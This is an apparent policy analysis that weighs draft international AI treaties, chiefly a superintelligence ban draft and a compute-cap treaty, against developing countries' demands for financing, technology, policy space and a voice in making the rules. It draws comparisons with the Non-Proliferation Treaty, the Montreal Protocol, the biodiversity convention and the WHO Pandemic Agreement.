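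The two compute-based treaties and the Dennis paper were written mainly by people who work for research or campaign groups in rich countries, though some of them may have grown up in developing countries. One of the Dennis paper's eight authors works for the United Nations but contributed in a personal capacity. The Oxford workshop drew experts from both North and South, but it was not a consultation with the governments that would have to ratify a treaty.

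*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the firmest requests. It asks the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. Four of its ten authors work in Brazil, South Africa or India. The wording is much stronger than a duty to collaborate in good faith, but the seven rich governments would have to bind themselves by a treaty or a contract before anyone could enforce the guarantees.

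Dennis and colleagues recommend a dedicated forum where recipient countries could discuss what they want and how to provide it. They also recommend that low- and middle-income countries take part in decisions about all AI governance, including safety rules, not only benefit sharing.

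## The draft clauses measured against the demands and against earlier treaties

A foreign ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta invited to sign a draft AI treaty would compare it with what the Group of 77 (G77) has asked for, even though nobody wrote the drafts as an answer to the Group. The table below makes that comparison. Its last two columns show the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's revised draft against superintelligence and the World Internet Conference's plan, which covers more of the six demands than any other proposal outside the UN.

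"Binding" means a legal duty or right, "voluntary" means a request that the giver may refuse, and "aspirational" means a goal that assigns no one a specific task. The Group's column shows the kind of provision it asked for. The labels in the last two columns would apply if states adopted the proposals as written.

| Demand | Resolution 78/311 | Global Digital Compact | Group of 77 in 2026 | Superintelligence draft | World Internet Conference plan |
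|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Aspirational | Voluntary | Aspirational | Binding: parties may own chips and buy them, under monitoring | Voluntary |
| Skills and institutions | Voluntary | Voluntary | Aspirational | Absent | Voluntary |
| Financing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary |
| Technology | Voluntary, on mutually agreed terms | Voluntary, on mutually agreed terms | Aspirational; on concessional terms in one statement | Absent | Voluntary |
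| Policy space | Aspirational | Aspirational | Aspirational | Binding limits, with freedom for small training runs | Aspirational |
| Participation in making the rules | Aspirational | Binding on the UN, which had to set up two bodies | Aspirational | Binding right to attend and advise, with no vote | Aspirational |

The superintelligence draft is the only text in the table that would bind governments, and it contains nothing on skills, money or technology. The texts that cover those demands are not binding. The table omits the 2023 compute-cap treaty because its benefit article would be binding on all the demands but doesn't address any of them specifically.

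The demands in the Group of 77's column are modest. In July the Group asked for "innovative voluntary financing options". A treaty's sponsors would probably be wrong to conclude from this that a voluntary fund and some training would be enough, because the Group was addressing a meeting that could not create obligations and where nothing had been asked of its members. Developing countries have obtained much more from treaties that required something of them.

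Financing is probably the most important thing a treaty could provide. A right to buy chips is worth little to a country that cannot pay for them, and by the earlier estimate a national cluster of 16 chips costs about $2.3 million to own and run for four years. Skills cost less to provide, and every UN text already covers them. The value of a promise to transfer technology depends on its terms, so the wording of older treaties is important.

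Policy space is the one demand that more money cannot meet. Participation is the cheapest to improve, because giving developing countries a vote costs the other parties no money, though they do give up some control.

### What earlier treaties promised

Developing countries' diplomats already know what a benefit clause can look like.

| Text | Verb | Who gives | Price or conditions | If the help does not come |
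|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article IV | "undertake to facilitate"; "shall also co-operate" | All parties; those "in a position to do so" | Peaceful use only; no price stated | No remedy in the article |
| Montreal Protocol (as amended in 1990), Articles 5, 10 and 10A | "shall take every practicable step" | Industrialised parties pay into a fund | "fair and most favourable conditions" | The recipient can report that it is unable to comply |
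| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992), Article 16 | "undertakes" to provide or facilitate | All parties; developed ones provide money | Concessional terms "where mutually agreed" | The convention links developing countries' compliance to the help |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025), Articles 11 and 12 | "shall" promote | States promote; manufacturers supply | "as mutually agreed" | Manufacturers' contracts are binding |
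| Compute-cap treaty (2023), Article VII | "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" | All parties equally | None stated | No remedy |
| Superintelligence draft (2025), preamble | "seeking to preserve access" | Nobody | Monitoring | No remedy |

Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nothing in the treaty may affect the "inalienable right" of its parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. The parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Those able to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for poorer regions. The article does not specify who pays or how much, but a developing country can cite it when a supplier refuses an export licence.

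In the notes to their preamble, Scher and colleagues quote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's principle that the benefits of nuclear technology "should be available for peaceful purposes to all Parties". Their discussion of precedents does not quote Article IV, which makes that principle an obligation.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains the compute-cap treaty, also lists the nuclear treaty among its sources. The compute-cap treaty's benefit article more closely resembles Article VI of the nuclear treaty, in which the parties undertake to negotiate "in good faith" on "effective measures" to end the arms race and disarm. Developing countries have complained about Article VI for decades because it requires negotiation but sets no deadline for a result. The compute-cap treaty has a similar clause about an AI arms race. *A few comments on the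 proposed treaty*, a reader's response, quotes the two compute-cap clauses together and asks of the arms race clause, "What might this actually entail?", a question that applies equally to the benefit clause.

### The Montreal Protocol's bargain

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. As amended in 1990, it gave developing countries probably the best terms they have obtained in a treaty of this kind. Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs" if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. Article 10 created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of complying. Industrialised countries pay into it according to the UN's scale of assessments, so donors do not set the size of their own contributions.

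Article 10A, on technology, requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that developing countries quickly receive the best available substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions", and it does not use the words "mutually agreed".

Article 5 also recognises that developing countries' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises on money and technology. If the help is inadequate and a country cannot make its cuts, it can notify the secretariat. The other parties must then consider the problem at their next meeting, and may not start non-compliance proceedings against that country until they have done so.

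The superintelligence draft gives every party, rich or poor, the same 120 days to move its large chip clusters into declared facilities, and requires each party to update its register of them at least every 90 days. A country with no large clusters would have little to register, but it would still need an agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers and can punish forbidden work. The draft has no exemption for parties that lack the staff to meet these obligations.

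The difference makes sense because a ten-year delay in phasing out refrigerants did limited damage, whereas a ten-year exemption from a ban on superintelligence could defeat the ban. That justifies applying the training limits to everyone immediately, but it does not justify withholding the money or the protection from a country that cannot afford an inspectorate.

### What "mutually agreed" came to mean

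Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity are expected to conserve species and facilitate access to their genetic resources, many of which are in developing countries. Under Article 16, developing countries should receive relevant technology on "fair and most favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms where mutually agreed". The article also protects patents, so a seller can decline to give a discount, but the buyer can still argue that the terms should be "fair and most favourable".

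The convention also requires developed countries to provide new and additional money, and like the Montreal Protocol, it acknowledges that how well developing countries meet their obligations will depend on this help. The United States, the country with the most AI, never ratified the convention, so it has not accepted even these softer terms for biotechnology.

The latest model is the Pandemic Agreement, which World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025. Article 11 requires each party, "as appropriate", to "promote and otherwise facilitate or incentivize" the transfer of technology for making vaccines, medicines and tests (WHO, 2025). A government could meet this duty by offering a tax break to companies that license their products abroad, even if no company claimed it.

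Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement fought hardest over whether to call technology transfer "voluntary". The Global Observatory's *How the Landmark Pandemic Agreement Addresses Technology Transfer* (2025) reports that the talks at times seemed likely to collapse over the word. Developing countries feared it would add to the pressure on them not to use their existing rights under trade law to override patents in some circumstances.

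The compromise dropped "voluntary" and kept "as mutually agreed". A footnote in the WHO text defines the phrase as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", and leaves the parties' rights and obligations under other agreements unchanged. Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025) considers this useful because governments keep whatever rights they had to compel access when an owner refuses. Third World Resurgence, the magazine of a campaigning network based in Malaysia, argues, however, that production will be hard to spread without guaranteed transfers. Both are right, since the footnote preserves existing rights without adding any.

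An AI treaty that copied the footnote would protect much less, because a government that can sometimes authorise a local factory to make a patented medicine cannot authorise a local company to run a model whose secret weights are on a server in California. Negotiators on the Global Digital Compact had already made a similar exchange in 2024. They removed "voluntary" and kept "on mutually agreed terms", but did not include the sentence about other rights.

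Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement is more promising because it specifies quantities. Under binding contracts with the WHO, participating manufacturers are to give it rapid access to a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests they make during a pandemic emergency. They must donate at least 10% of their production and reserve the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. States left the detailed rules to an annex, but the article already sets out who supplies the goods and roughly how much.

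An AI treaty could set aside computing power in the same way. Sixteen chips for each of the Group's 134 members would total 2,144, about 2% of the chips in a single 100,000-chip data centre. The superintelligence draft puts every large cluster on a register, so inspectors could check such a contribution with little extra work.

The wording on price has become less generous over time. In 1990 the ozone treaty required favourable conditions. In 1992 the biodiversity treaty made concessional terms subject to agreement, and the Pandemic Agreement's article on technology transfer omits them. In May 2026 the Group of 77 asked for AI technology "on concessional and preferential terms", which is the 1992 wording without the requirement for agreement. Developing countries dispute how well rich countries have kept the nuclear and biodiversity promises, but the ozone fund has paid out billions of dollars.

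### Why the drafts look inadequate

Developing countries have some reason to expect four things from a treaty that limits what they may do: a protected right to peaceful use, help with the costs, technology on good terms, and some recourse if the help does not arrive. No earlier treaty in the table provides all four in full, but each provides at least one or two. The superintelligence draft offers a narrow protected right to peaceful use and none of the other three. The compute-cap treaty commits its parties to work towards global benefits but does not require them to succeed.

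This expectation is an inference, because no developing country's government appears to have published a view on either draft. A government might also accept weaker terms in an emergency. Still, the drafts are less generous than the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many developing countries already consider a poor bargain. Supporters of the drafts have several answers to this criticism.

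### Safety as the benefit

One answer is that a treaty that prevents a catastrophe needs no other benefit. Scher and colleagues base their case on survival, but safety can also help an economy in more ordinary ways. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that investment in safety and security supports innovation and long-term development. For example, a hospital has more reason to buy a diagnostic tool if it can test the tool on its own patients' data.

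A halt on superintelligence would protect Malawi whether or not it signed the treaty. But Malawi would need trained people and money to test AI in its hospitals, and the superintelligence draft provides neither. A clause funding testing centres would therefore serve both a treaty's sponsors and the countries they want to join it.

The ozone precedent weakens the argument that shared safety is enough to secure developing countries' cooperation. Rich countries paid developing countries to help protect the ozone layer, even though its loss would have harmed those countries too. The fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. Negotiators had China and India particularly in mind, and both joined soon afterwards.

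If superintelligence is far more dangerous than ultraviolet light, rich parties have even more reason to pay, and they could easily afford a few thousand chips.

### Whether limits on the leaders narrow the gap

Another answer is that a cap would hurt the leaders most. It would stop them from pulling further ahead in training, but it would do less to change who owns the machines that run existing models.

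In 2025 the United States and China had 90% of the processing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The draft lets owners keep their chips in monitored facilities, and it lets the United States and China jointly limit world production to replacements and "modest expansion". If existing owners bought the new chips in proportion to what they already had, other countries' share would stay at 10% indefinitely.

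The result would be very different if other countries had first claim on the expansion. Suppose that world capacity grew by 5% a year and all the growth went to countries other than the United States and China. Their capacity would rise from 10 units out of 100 to about 38 out of 128 in five years, or nearly 30%. They would still have to pay for the chips, and Japan and the Gulf states could afford more than Malawi could. But a rule reserving part of the expansion for developing countries would narrow the gap without requiring American or Chinese companies to give up any chips they already have.

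Without such a rule, the reply is only half right.

### Countries with no plans for frontier models

The superintelligence draft sets its cap on training well below the frontier, so it could restrict developing countries even though most of them have no plans to train a frontier model. Supporters of a cap can fairly say that a limit on only the largest training runs would not affect most of these countries.

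The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Scher and colleagues estimate in the draft that 16 H100 chips would reach it in about 731 days, or about 281,000 chip-hours (16 × 731 × 24). At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing would cost roughly $700,000. A real project would cost several times as much, because it would also need many trial runs, data and staff, but a medium-sized ministry could still afford it.

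The United Arab Emirates, a member of the Group of 77, has already passed the limit. In 2023 a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), the training took about 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the limit. The Emirates are much richer than most of the Group, but the cost of training an equally capable model has fallen quickly since then.

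A halt might last for decades, so a country's present plans are a poor guide to what it would give up. Many countries used hardly any ozone-damaging chemicals in 1990, but the Montreal Protocol gave them extra time to comply, largely because they expected to need more refrigerators later.

A cap set above today's frontier would make this reply much stronger. The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues could set such a cap, because its threshold is not yet fixed. Supporters of the superintelligence draft have to defend the loss of some national language models as well as frontier models.

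### Keeping today's models

The last common reply is that people could keep using the AI that already exists. This would be very valuable, because existing models can translate, write software and help a nurse interpret symptoms, and many countries have barely started using them.

The reply is weaker if a treaty is signed late, because a late treaty might have to restrict the use of models as well as their training. *The Closing Window* (2026), which analyses a regime modelled on the superintelligence draft, adds that governments would have to consolidate and monitor even small clusters that could run catastrophically dangerous models. The draft exempts a cluster of 16 chips from monitoring, and that exemption might then end.

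Neither compute-based draft stops the supplier of a closed model from raising its price or closing the service, so a country could lose access to a model that is still legal. Bioni and colleagues describe access to AI as "fragile and reversible" and suggest binding access rights and continuity clauses, which would oblige a supplier to keep a service running. They also favour small, efficient models, which a country can run without a large data centre.

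Existing models will also become outdated. A model trained in 2026 will not know the medical guidelines of 2035. Engineers could give it new documents to consult or train it a little further, and the superintelligence draft would allow both within limits. This reply is therefore stronger than the others, if the treaty protects access and governments sign it before they have to restrict the use of models too.

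### What better benefits would not settle

Some objections would remain even if the drafters added money and technology. Governments may not want to give up freedom to set their own policies in exchange for help. Wiaterek and Snoeij consider it uncertain how far benefit sharing would increase developing countries' control over technology. A ministry that accepts a donated service, for example, could get a better product but make fewer of the decisions itself.

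But the Group of 77's members are willing to accept some limits, even though they insist on policy space. Nearly all of them have renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all accept the Montreal Protocol's rules on ozone-depleting chemicals. Both treaties gave them some assurance of eventual equal treatment. The Montreal Protocol allowed poor countries more time but required every country to phase out the same main chemicals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least obliges the states with nuclear weapons to negotiate about giving them up.

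The revised superintelligence draft places no comparable duty on the owners of the strongest existing models. The compute-cap treaty treats countries more equally, since it bans possession of any model above its limit, including American and Chinese ones. Pakistan might find that fairer, although its hospitals would also lose access to the banned models.

Participation would be easier to improve. When consensus fails, decisions about the ozone fund need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other countries, so neither group can outvote the other. The superintelligence draft gives the final decision to the United States and China, which also decide on surprise inspections. Indonesia could ask for an inspection of an American data centre, but the United States could refuse.

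*Voice and Access in AI* proposes strengthening regional bodies so that countries with little AI have more influence. A regional seat on the council would give African governments a vote without making the council wait for all 54 of them. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues go further, counting globally legitimate decision-making as one of three main challenges, alongside AI's benefits and its risks.

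The offer also comes with threats. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, "even if some are reluctant", because of the two countries' influence. According to MIRI, a party would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders itself, but it would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. Under the draft, parties would also agree not to retaliate against military or other action that meets its conditions. A government could therefore lose the right to impose sanctions on the United States or China for bombing a data centre in a neighbouring country.

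Other treaties also penalize countries that don't join. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, but its parties may exempt a country that can show it follows the rules. The superintelligence draft has no such exemption for chip sales, so a country that observed every limit but stayed out because it objected to the council would still face a presumption of denial. Adding an exemption would weaken the incentive to sign but strengthen the claim that the treaty is about safety.

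Scher and colleagues see value in paying scientists and companies to comply, but their draft agreement has no equivalent for poor countries. They cite an international centre that, from 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. They also suggest that governments could buy chips from owners or subsidise electricity for those who move their chips into monitored facilities.

### A claim to development and a reason to sign

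The two sides also disagree about what the benefits are for. In July the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for help because its members need hospitals, skills and a share in the technology, and it offered no limits on AI in return. The UN resolutions do not propose exchanging help for limits either.

Most of the treaty drafters start from the dangers of AI. The summary of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* lists the cap, emergency plans, an enforcement agency and other safeguards, but not benefit sharing. Scholefield and colleagues treat benefits as an additional incentive for states to sign, though they acknowledge that benefits matter for other reasons too. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar motive, especially among leading AI states, for making access conditional on accepting common governance rules. Cass-Beggs, Clare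 and colleagues are an exception, since they list sharing the benefits before controlling the risks.

A diplomat from the Group could reasonably object to a treaty that offers, in return for restraint, help the Group already considers due. The treaty's sponsor could answer that no rich country has agreed to pay for that help, so a conditional offer is better than none. Both positions make sense, and better wording on technology transfer would not reconcile them.

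The Montreal Protocol requires contributions to its fund to be additional to other financial transfers, so in principle a donor cannot relabel existing aid as payment for ozone protection. An AI treaty could likewise require contributions to be additional to existing aid for AI capacity building. Without that rule, a donor might move money from an existing training programme into the treaty's fund, and a country that signed would receive no more money than before.

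Copying the ozone fund would still disappoint much of the Group, because the fund pays the extra cost of complying and was not meant to pay for development in general. India might be able to show that an AI cap had forced it to cancel an expensive project, but Malawi, with no such project, could claim little beyond the salaries of a few inspectors. Although the ozone fund is the best precedent for making rich countries pay, most of the money from a similar AI fund would go to the countries nearest the frontier.

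Under the Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, countries provide samples and genetic data about dangerous pathogens and gain a claim on the resulting products, which are distributed according to public health need. The nearest equivalent in AI may be data, which the Group now calls "a strategic resource". But a cap on training would make that data less valuable, because a company barred from training a larger model has less use for new text in Hausa or Quechua. The treaty would therefore weaken one of the few bargaining assets that the poorest members have.
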